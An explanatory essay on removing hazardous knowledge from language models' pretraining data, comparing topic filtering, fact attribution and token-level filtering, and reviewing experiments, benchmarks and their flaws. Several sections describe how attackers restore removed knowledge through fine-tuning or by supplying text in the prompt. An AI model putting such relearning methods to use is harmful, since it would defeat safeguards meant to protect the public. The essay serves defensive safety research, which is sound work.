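# Fact attribution and topic filtering as ways to keep hazardous knowledge out of language models

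## Two ways to choose which training data to remove

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from its pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which it first learns. Some of that text contains hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber means. A developer can remove such text before training, but must first decide which documents to remove. Topic filtering removes every document that a keyword list or a classifier assigns to an unwanted subject, such as virology. Fact attribution, also called fact tracing, starts from a particular fact and finds the training documents that state it or that caused a model to know it. The developer can then remove only those documents and keep the rest of the virology text. Tracing is appealing because most of virology is harmless and much of it is useful,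 but it is less clear whether tracing would make a model less dangerous.

### How a model picks up a fact

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. No step stores a fact in one place. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes inserting new factual statements into the training of OLMo-7B, an open model, and tracking the probability that the model gave them. The probability rose each time the model trained on a statement and partly fell back over the following steps, so the model's knowledge was what remained after many small gains and partial losses. The gain was largest when the test repeated the wording of the training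 text, smaller when it reworded the text, and smallest when the answer required combining pieces of information.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that the frequency of a fact in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), the relevant frequency is the number of documents that state the specific fact and attach it to the right name, and the general fame of the subject is only a rough guide. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that frequency alone could not explain what models learned and forgot during training. Varied wording also helps models learn facts. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which adding paraphrases raised the memorisation of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. This makes a fact harder to remove, because it may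 appear in many documents under many wordings, and the removal has to reach enough of them.

A developer could instead train on everything and suppress the dangerous knowledge afterwards, but suppressed knowledge tends to come back. The usual methods are refusal training and unlearning, which alters a finished model so that it stops giving certain answers. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training that anyone with a copy of the model can run, often reverses both. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning and other direct changes to the parameters often restored an unlearned model's accuracy to near that of the original. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports recovery even when the fine-tuning text shares only its sentence form with the forgotten material, though in *Beyond Forgetting* unrelated text had no such effect. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*,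 concede that their own unlearning method does not prevent relearning in openly released models, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that existing safeguards last several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. If a model never learned the knowledge, an attacker has nothing to recover and must teach it from scratch, which takes text and computing power. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model whose developers wanted it to know more facts, notes that gaps left by pretraining can be hard to fill later with limited computing power.

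### Filtering by topic

Topic filtering scores each document for how strongly it belongs to the unwanted subject and deletes those that score above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues built such a filter for knowledge related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 biology papers, then pruned the results to a blocklist of 6,178 terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. One version of the filter removed all the other documents. Another version used a classifier, a small language model trained by the team on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, to give each of them a score between 0 and 1.

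The filter's threshold is a free choice that affects how much data it removes. At 0.0105, it removed about 5% of the documents meant for the last phase of training, compared with about 2% at 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses a harmless fact as an example, that Carleton College is in the United States. Suppose a developer wanted to keep a model from knowing this fact by using a topic filter. The developer picks the subject "American colleges" and draws up a blocklist with entries such as "liberal arts college", "admissions office" and "alumni". Carleton's own admissions page contains all of these terms, the classifier scores it at 0.97, and the filter removes it. The filter also removes an Oregon college's admissions page that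 never mentions Carleton. But a cyclist's blog post about riding past Carleton College in Minnesota contains none of the listed terms, so it stays in the corpus and can still teach the model the fact.

### Tracing a fact

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) defines fact tracing as the task of identifying the training examples that taught a model to make a particular factual assertion. To use fact tracing for removal, the developer writes the fact as a query, scores every document in the corpus against it, and deletes the highest-scoring documents. For the college, Chang and colleagues write the query as a prompt with its answer: "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". If the scoring works well, the cyclist's blog post now ranks near the top and the Oregon page far down.

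The developer still has to decide how far down the ranked list of documents to cut. If forty documents reveal the fact and the developer deletes the top ten, at least thirty remain. Somebody also has to write down the facts, which is harmless in the college example, but a list of hazardous facts would itself be dangerous. For this reason, Li and colleagues avoided directly compiling sensitive information. A subject label such as "virology" reveals no dangerous facts, and it covers those that nobody thought to list.

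The choice of what to remove then depends on the score, and "attribution" has two easily confused meanings. One is entailment, the relation between a passage and a fact that the passage states or logically implies. The other is influence, the estimated change in a model's output if a training document were added or removed.

Deciding whether a passage entails a fact requires reading it, and some cases are unclear. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model that can learn Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says so, or infer it from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu. Chang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether web passages entailed a fact, then checked a sample by hand. They found 13% false positives and 11% false negatives, and just over half of the errors were passages that implied the fact without strictly entailing it.

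A document influences a model's answer if it helps cause that answer, even if it never mentions the fact. A thousand pages about other colleges in Minnesota, for example, may make a model more likely to answer "USA" when the prompt names a college. Chang and colleagues found that some of the documents their method, TrackStar, ranked as influential supported an answer only by reinforcing what usually follows a certain type of question or kind of name.

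The direct way to measure influence would be to train the model again without the document, which nobody can afford to do for each document in a large corpus. The standard estimate, as Akyürek and colleagues give it, is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_q) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z_q, \hat\theta)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $z$ is the training document, $z_q$ is the query, and $\hat\theta$ denotes the trained model's parameters. $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability.

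- The document gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$, holds one number per parameter: how fast the loss on the document would change if that parameter moved slightly. It gives the direction in which training on the document pulls the model.
- The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, turns that pull into an actual shift. The Hessian $H$ records how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves as the parameters move. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the corpus holds a parameter in place and one more document hardly moves it.
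- The query gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(z_q, \hat\theta)$, converts the shift into a change in the loss on the query. A negative result means that extra weight on the document would make the answer "USA" more probable.

A toy model with two parameters shows what the middle term does. The query gradient is (2, 1), and documents A and B have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their dot products with the query gradient are 4 and 2, so A looks twice as important. If the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, dividing by the curvature cuts A's score to 1 and leaves B's at 2. The minus sign makes the scores −1 and −2, so B is the stronger supporter. A document that a method ranks as supporting the output is called a proponent.

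The derivation holds for convex losses, which have a simple bowl shape. A language model's loss is not convex, so the score would be an approximation even if it were calculated in full. The calculation also has to be simplified, because the Hessian of a model with eight billion parameters has eight billion rows and eight billion columns.

The formula estimates the effect of one document while all the others stay in the training data. If fifty documents state where Carleton is, the model may already answer "USA" with near certainty. The query gradient is then close to zero, and every document gets a small score. Akyürek and colleagues call a version of this problem saturation. But any one of the fifty might still teach the model the fact if the other forty-nine were removed. A developer who wants to remove the fact therefore has good reason to consider which documents entail it, even when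 their measured influence is low.

BM25 is a much older method that needs no gradients. It is a ranking formula from search engines that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, so "Carleton" counts for far more than "country". Because BM25 doesn't use the model, it takes little compute but can only find documents that resemble the query in their wording.

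### Counting mistakes

Recall and precision measure how well any of these methods selects the target documents, meaning those that should be removed. Recall is the share of target documents that the method removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are targets. Suppose forty documents in a corpus reveal where Carleton is, and a method removes fifty documents, including thirty of those forty. Recall is 30/40, or 75%, and a model can still learn the fact from the ten target documents that remain. Precision is 30/50, or 60%, because the method removed twenty documents unnecessarily.

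On the harder of two test sets, the biology blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues had 98.21% recall and 44.02% precision, meaning that it missed very few of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of those it flagged should have been kept. Roughly a third of the documents in that test set were ones that should be removed, a far higher share than one would expect on the open web, and many of the rest came from neighbouring fields, so the percentages would differ on a real corpus.

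A filter's recall also isn't comparable to a tracer's, because a filter is meant to find documents on the subject, while a tracer is meant to find documents that convey the fact. A filter could have a recall of 100% because it found every page about American colleges, and still miss the cyclist's blog.

### Measuring what a model still knows

The purpose of selecting documents is to control what the trained model knows. Researchers cannot publish a test of real hazardous knowledge, so most public experiments use less dangerous knowledge from the same fields as a proxy. The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Li and colleagues had specialists write four-option multiple-choice questions about precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous knowledge, and removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has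 3,668 questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, and the rest are on cybersecurity. In the same report, four openly released models score between 78% and 86% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly notes that the chemistry part does not test whether a model could use its knowledge in a multi-step task.

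The multiple-choice format also lets a model get many questions right without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They also showed three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. When they dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right, their unfiltered model's score fell from 52.79% on the full biology test to 43.20% on the remaining 868 questions. A score in the forties on the original test may therefore reflect very little knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also made another version of the test that hides the options and compares the probability a model gives to each answer separately.

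To test the proxy, Li and colleagues compared models' scores on the public questions with their scores on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. That is encouraging, but the unlearning method targeted a whole field, and the scores could diverge under fact attribution. If a developer traced the public WMDP questions and deleted only the documents behind them, the public score would fall, but the model might still answer the withheld questions as well as before. A fair test of tracing needs questions that the developer did not trace.

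### What would count as an improvement

The contrast between filtering and tracing combines three choices that a developer can make separately: whether to target a subject or a fact, whether to select data with a classifier or with attribution, and whether to remove whole documents or only some of their tokens. For example, a blocklist with the single entry "Carleton College" uses a crude tool to target something close to one fact, while a developer could use attribution to remove a whole subject by pooling the gradients of several hundred virology questions. If an experiment deleted traced sentences and did better than a filter that deletes whole pages, the improvement might come entirely from deleting smaller pieces of text rather than from tracing.

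With the other choices held fixed, fact attribution improves on topic filtering if it leaves a model with less hazardous knowledge at the same benign loss and at a cost a developer can afford. Benign loss is the harmless text removed, or the harmless ability lost, as a side effect. The methods must be compared at equal benign loss because a stricter threshold or a longer deletion list lowers hazardous knowledge and raises benign loss together, so any method can look safer if it deletes enough. To measure benign loss, O'Brien and colleagues tested general knowledge on 53 subjects outside biology and tested high-school and college biology separately, because a filter aimed at dangerous biology is likely to damage ordinary biology first.

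Topic filtering takes so little computation that fact attribution would be hard-pressed to match it. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running their most computationally intensive filter added 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model.

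## Models trained from scratch without a subject area

The most direct test of topic filtering is to train two models that differ only in their data, one on the whole corpus and one on a filtered version, and give both the same tests. Two teams published such experiments on hazardous knowledge in August 2025, and fact attribution would have to beat their results. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and described their filter in enough detail for others to copy it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports on a filter built at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gives far less detail about the training.

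### Building the filters

O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion came from a mix of web pages, academic papers, encyclopedia articles and practice exercises. The team included extra scientific text in this final phase so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for filtering to make a measurable difference.

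The blocklist came from 24,453 biology papers that Li and colleagues had assembled alongside WMDP. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, extracted terms from the papers and kept those it classified as relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that appeared mostly in general biology papers. The remaining list was still broad, and a random sample includes "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

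Used alone, the blocklist removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase. In a milder version of the filter, a classifier, ModernBERT-Large, rechecked the flagged documents in the final phase, which reduced removal there to 4.96%. The classifier scores a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Its training examples included papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and magazine articles, because the same knowledge can appear in a corpus in any of those forms. The filtered models trained twice on some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

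The collection used to build the blocklist includes papers from which Li and colleagues wrote WMDP questions, so the filter and its test share some sources. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, but a developer filtering a field without such a collection should expect somewhat worse results.

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of recognising text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least compute counted dangerous names from a list. Another, FastText, learned which words and word pairs indicate harmful text. A "canary" method compared how well an ordinary model and a model trained on weapons-related text predicted a document, on the reasoning that the second model would predict dangerous documents better. The two most accurate methods used language models to classify text. One used a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and the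 other used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with written rules in its prompt.

Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents with which to rank the methods, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology exam questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version of it trained only to be helpful answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. The team then calculated each method's F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Sonnet with its written rules scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so the team used the small model. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, adding documents from a larger pool to the filtered data so that both models in a pair saw the same number of documents. They describe the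 models only as medium-sized and do not report how much text the filter removed.

### What the filtered models no longer knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on their two cleaned-up versions of the WMDP biology test, one without the guessable questions and one with the answer options hidden. A model that guesses would score about 25% on both. MMLU is a general multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

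| Filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 47.08% |
| Blocklist alone throughout | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 47.29% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the final phase | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 54.05% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 51.81% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, most versions lost seven or eight points, none lost more than nine, and all stayed well above chance. Test-taking tricks probably account for part of this above-chance performance. The blocklist-only model still scored 49% on the 405 questions that the researchers had set aside as guessable.

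Filtered models' lower scores on the WMDP questions are better explained by ignorance of the subject than by the filter having removed exam-like text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered model and a filtered one on another 98,764 multiple-choice questions, which they first screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on WMDP, and the gap between them did not change.

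At Anthropic, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, which looks odd for a drop of 2.9 points. They count only the accuracy above the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model kept 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four options, the unfiltered model would have known about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%.

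Subtracting chance is reasonable, but when the starting score is this close to chance, small errors can change the result a lot. Each accuracy has an error of 0.4 points, and if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. Using 25% accuracy as the chance level is also doubtful, since a model can score higher with test-taking tricks alone. If a model with no relevant knowledge would score 28%, the same two accuracies would mean a reduction of 51%. The reported 33% reduction comes from one of several thresholds that the team tried.

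The same formula makes the two experiments roughly comparable. The version of the O'Brien filter that used the classifier in the final phase removed 50% of the above-chance score on multiple choice and 84% when the options were hidden, so the choice of test can matter as much as the choice of filter. The two experiments used different tests and models, so these results don't prove that this filter was the better one.

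### Why a better classifier made a worse filter

Chen and colleagues also combined their small fine-tuned model with Sonnet, the judge that had ranked first on the synthetic documents. The model trained on the data filtered this way did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained with no filtering, although the combination should have improved the filter.

The team offers two possible explanations but tested neither. The first is that real web documents may differ so much from the synthetic ones that the F1 scores were a poor guide. For example, a classifier for text about American colleges might do very well on exam answers about colleges but misclassify a cyclist's blog. The second is that harm is hard to define in a written rule, and a model learns the finer distinctions better from labelled examples.

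The way the two classifiers were combined may also have mattered. Chen and colleagues call the combination a two-step classifier, which suggests that Sonnet reviewed the documents the small model had already flagged. If so, Sonnet could only put documents back into the corpus. If it cleared dangerous documents along with harmless ones, the filtered corpus would have ended up close to the original. That would explain why filtering didn't help, but not why it made things slightly worse, which may have been chance.

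A difference of 0.02 in F1 on artificial text did not predict which filter would work. Tracing methods have the same problem. Even when a method ranks documents well on a benchmark, researchers still have to retrain a model without the documents it identifies and test which questions the model can no longer answer.

### Putting the knowledge back

The main attraction of filtering over unlearning is that it should be harder for an attacker to undo. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the papers they had used to build the blocklist, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice updating all the parameters and twice updating only a small added set. For comparison, they protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous text. The filtered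 models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

In financial terms, this resistance is modest. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not much, but argue that obtaining the text would be the main obstacle. They point out that the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, even though their contents are fairly harmless. How much an attacker would need to spend on dangerous text is unknown.

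Later experiments differ widely on how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the filtering. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia without its biology articles. The model needed 85 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered one. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of an educational web corpus and trained models of up to about a billion parameters. Their largest filtered model matched an unfiltered one on medical text after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning.

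Both studies measured when the loss on the removed subject returns to the unfiltered model's level, but their results differ by a factor of 850. They used different corpora, and Glarou and Jaggi let the attacker use whichever training settings worked fastest. A model might also get better at predicting medical abstracts by learning their style, well before it learns much medicine. Neither figure is comparable to the 305 million tokens reported by O'Brien and colleagues, who measured answers to questions. The most cautious conclusion is that filtering lasts longer than unlearning in the published comparisons with large language models, but how much longer depends heavily on the measure used.

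Glarou and Jaggi also tried training against the removed documents at intervals during pretraining, to make the model worse at predicting them. At the largest model size, the attacker then needed about twenty times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

Filtering offers no protection when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made models fail even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

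A model trained without a subject area can still use hazardous text it is given, and how much this matters depends on who has the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with a search tool good enough to supply the model with this text could simply read the results. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could even benefit, by giving trusted users a database of the sensitive material and withholding it from everyone else. Fact attribution would have the same weakness, since it too only controls what the model learned in training.

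### Larger models and narrower targets

Experiments suggest that filtering reduces the targeted capabilities more in larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) mainly propose a different technique that confines dangerous knowledge to removable parts of a model, but they compare it with data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed capabilities and stayed small on the others.

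Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models predicted how a mutation changes a protein. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the unwanted subject therefore widens as the models grow.

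The protein experiment also compared narrow and broad filters, which bears on whether a developer should remove a whole subject or only part of it. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the training entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. The broadest filter removed 42 times as much data as the narrowest, but in models with 650 million parameters, the resulting increase in loss on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large.

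It did so partly because one family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the damage in the largest model, and the narrow filter already covered human retroviruses. The damage also stayed largely within the families whose data Maiwald and colleagues removed. This suggests that filtering can spare neighbouring knowledge, but also that removing a few dangerous items may do little to weaken a model's knowledge of the rest. Proteins are an imperfect guide to facts, because a database labels each protein by its source, while a fact may appear unlabelled in the middle of a web page.

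Shilov and colleagues varied how broadly they filtered ordinary text. Their strict filter removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology then took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 8% more than the 85 million needed when only the biology articles were removed.

### Harmless text and harmless abilities lost

O'Brien and colleagues looked at random samples of what the milder filter had removed from the final phase. Many documents were what one would expect, such as papers on virology and public health. Others plainly weren't:

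- an encyclopedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short
- a news report about oil prices and the Omicron variant
- a programmer's question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering
- a set of French translation exercises, one of them about drought monitoring

Each of these had passed through both the blocklist and the classifier. The pandemic explains the first two, because it put virology terms into news about other subjects. The team had also used a language model to label web pages for the classifier, with instructions to count borderline cases as dangerous and to lean that way on technical text about COVID. The translation exercises may have been flagged because the classifier was trained only on English. Most of the removals from StackExchange, the question-and-answer site where the C# question appeared, were probably mistakes.

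Filtering did not visibly damage general knowledge. MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points with the blocklist alone and by 0.1 with the classifier in the final phase. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in prose, code, general knowledge, or natural science at their chosen threshold. Mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others. When they made the filter more aggressive, scores in ordinary chemistry and biology fell first.

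These tests are imprecise, though. LAMBADA rose by seven points in the model whose final phase went through the classifier, but a biology filter shouldn't make a model better at guessing the last word of a story. O'Brien and colleagues also report two different LAMBADA scores, 47.08% and 51.87%, for what appears to be the same unfiltered model. When scores vary this much for no obvious reason, a real loss of a point or two can go unnoticed.

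O'Brien and colleagues excluded the virology and medical genetics parts of MMLU from their tests of benign knowledge because these overlap with the WMDP questions. This sensibly keeps the two measures separate, but neither measure includes harmless virology, the knowledge the filter was most likely to destroy. Nobody checked whether the filtered models could still explain how a measles vaccine works. The team shows its scores for high-school and college biology only in a chart, and its claim of no apparent damage covers abilities outside biology.

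Glarou and Jaggi show more clearly how filtering out one subject can harm a model's knowledge of related ones. They removed the most medical 20% of the corpus, then measured each model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions, which is higher when the model gives those answers a lower probability. In their largest model, loss rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions, and only 0.03 on general ones. The filter was meant to spare biology, but loss rose about a third as much there as in medicine. Their filter removed far more than the one in O'Brien and colleagues, so the size of the effect won't carry over to that filter, but a test of general knowledge alone would have missed the harm to biology.

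Standard exams would miss other losses. A model that never read about the basketball tournament loses no marks on MMLU. The models trained by O'Brien and colleagues also scored only about 45% on MMLU, well behind others of their size, so they had little knowledge to lose. The researchers warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that benchmarks don't detect.

### Why a good classifier deletes mostly harmless text

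Simple arithmetic explains some of this waste. Suppose a developer wants to remove the 1,000 pages about American colleges from a corpus of one million pages, using a classifier that catches 98% of them and wrongly flags only 2% of the other pages.

The filter removes 980 of the 1,000 college pages, but it also removes 2% of the other 999,000 pages, which is 19,980. Fewer than 5% of the 20,960 pages the developer has deleted were about colleges.

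The same classifier would have looked superb in a laboratory test. On 1,000 college pages and 1,000 others, it would flag 980 of the first group and 20 of the second, for a precision of 98%. In general, if the wanted share of the corpus is $p$, the recall is $r$ and the rate of false alarms is $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is tiny, most of the deleted pages are false alarms. For half of the deleted pages to be about colleges, the classifier would have to make about a twentieth as many false alarms, or roughly one per thousand harmless pages. This is also why it is hard to tell from Anthropic's F1 scores how much harmless text the filter removed.

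Shilov and colleagues criticise the filter in O'Brien and colleagues for its 44% precision. That was the blocklist's score on a test set rich in targets, and its precision on the web was probably lower. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the corpus itself, but they used Llama to label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, and it classified only about 11% as containing the unwanted knowledge. If that rate holds for the whole corpus, the blocklist removed some 30 million harmless documents and 4 million that contained the unwanted knowledge.

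False alarms are a bigger problem for fact attribution than for topic filtering, because a single fact appears in far fewer documents than a subject does. A tracer that judged each document separately and wrongly flagged 2% of the irrelevant ones would be useless, since nearly everything it flagged would be irrelevant. Deleting a fixed number of documents from the top of a ranking limits how many are removed needlessly, but it only helps if the right documents are at the top.

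O'Brien and colleagues reply that better classifiers are "a tractable engineering problem" and that the errors are not an inherent limit of filtering. Their results partly support this. Adding the classifier to the final phase nearly halved the removals there and recovered most of the lost MMLU score, while the average score on dangerous biology rose by only half a point. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the difficulties. At Anthropic, a seemingly better classifier made the filter worse, which also suggests that the engineering may not be straightforward.

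Better classifiers would certainly have kept the text about the basketball tournament, but they would still remove some harmless material, because two of the problems don't come from classification errors. First, unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and deleting the document loses the rest of it. Second, some harmless documents are about the filtered subject. A perfect topic filter aimed at virology would delete a page that explains how the measles vaccine works, and a developer who wanted to keep that page would need a narrower target.

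## Removing words and passages instead of whole documents

When one sentence of a basketball report concerns a virus, a document filter must either keep that sentence or remove the whole report. Rathi and Radford avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens. Their filter still uses a classifier to target a whole subject, so it doesn't trace facts. Developers can therefore get any advantage token filtering has over document filtering without using attribution.

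Filtering tokens might remove facts that a document filter misses, as the college example shows. A document filter for "American colleges" kept the cyclist's blog post because one mention of Carleton doesn't make a post about colleges. A token filter could hide the words "Carleton College in Minnesota" and keep the rest of the post, even though nobody had listed that fact or searched for it.

Such passing mentions seem to be common. Rathi and Radford tried to filter medicine out of an educational web corpus. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but their token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77%. That figure is probably too high, because one false positive is enough to count a long document. More reliably, 37% of the documents were more than a tenth medical, which is still twice the share that the document classifier flagged. Filtering by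 document also removed a lot of non-medical text, since only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

### Labelling the tokens

Rathi and Radford wanted to train a model with little medical knowledge but intact knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They counted text as medical if it could be useful in a clinic. This definition includes diagnoses, treatments, virology and immunology but excludes public health, psychiatry and pregnancy. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because the existing tests of dangerous abilities only work on models larger than they could train.

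To train a token classifier, they first needed examples of text with every token marked as medical or not. Labels of this kind are hard to come by, and they can't come from a word list, because "virus" belongs to medicine in one sentence and to computer security in the next. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second neural network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many features respond to a recognisable topic, such as references to health. The labelling took three steps:

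1. They took a public sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for the open model Gemma 2 9B. One language model wrote a description of what each feature responds to, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of the 600 features were unusually active on it, meaning four standard deviations above their average. They required two because a single feature's description can mislead.
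3. They extended the label to any adjacent token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. The aim was to catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just its last word.

Running a nine-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over an entire corpus would take too much compute. Rathi and Radford therefore labelled a sample of 128,000 documents and trained a classifier that needs much less compute to reproduce the labels, which is called distillation. The classifier uses two small language models, one processing text left to right and the other right to left, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. A linear probe then computes a score as a weighted sum of the models' internal activity.

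The final version, with 224 million parameters in each direction, reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text. A pair of 61-million-parameter models trained for the task already reached 0.880, while a probe on the general-purpose ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million parameters, reached only 0.812. The document classifier built for comparison scored 0.941, so a weak classifier doesn't explain why document filtering did worse.

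### Masking a token or replacing it

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of keeping flagged tokens from teaching the model anything. In loss masking, the model reads the flagged tokens but gets no training on predicting them. If $m_i$ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, the training loss for a text is

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \,\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. In token removal, the training program also swaps each flagged token for a placeholder, so the model never reads it either.

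If "inserted the catheter" is flagged in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", masking means the model is never trained to predict "catheter", but it is still trained to predict "before lunch" with "catheter" in its context. Over many such sentences, it can learn what kind of text surrounds the word. Under removal, the model sees placeholders instead of the three flagged words.

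A token can matter more as context than as a prediction target. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) describes training models on text containing wrong words. When the wrong words followed a predictable pattern, masking the loss on them repaired none of the damage, because the model still used them as context for every later prediction. Marking the same words as unreliable repaired about 40% of the damage. The experiment studied noise rather than unwanted knowledge, but it may explain why removal suppressed medical knowledge more strongly than masking did.

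### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering damaged other abilities less than document filtering did. The headline result covers only medicine. At the largest size, token filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering.

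Each of these slowdown factors is a ratio $C_f / C_b$, where $C_f$ is the computation used to train the filtered model and $C_b$ is the computation needed to train an unfiltered model to the same loss on medical text. For example, if a model trained on token-filtered text with 7,000 units of computation has the same medical loss as an unfiltered model trained with one unit, the slowdown is 7,000.

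Developers usually increase a model's size and its training text together, so computation grows roughly with the square of the size. A factor of 7,000 in computation therefore corresponds to a factor of about 84 in size. By this estimate, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million.

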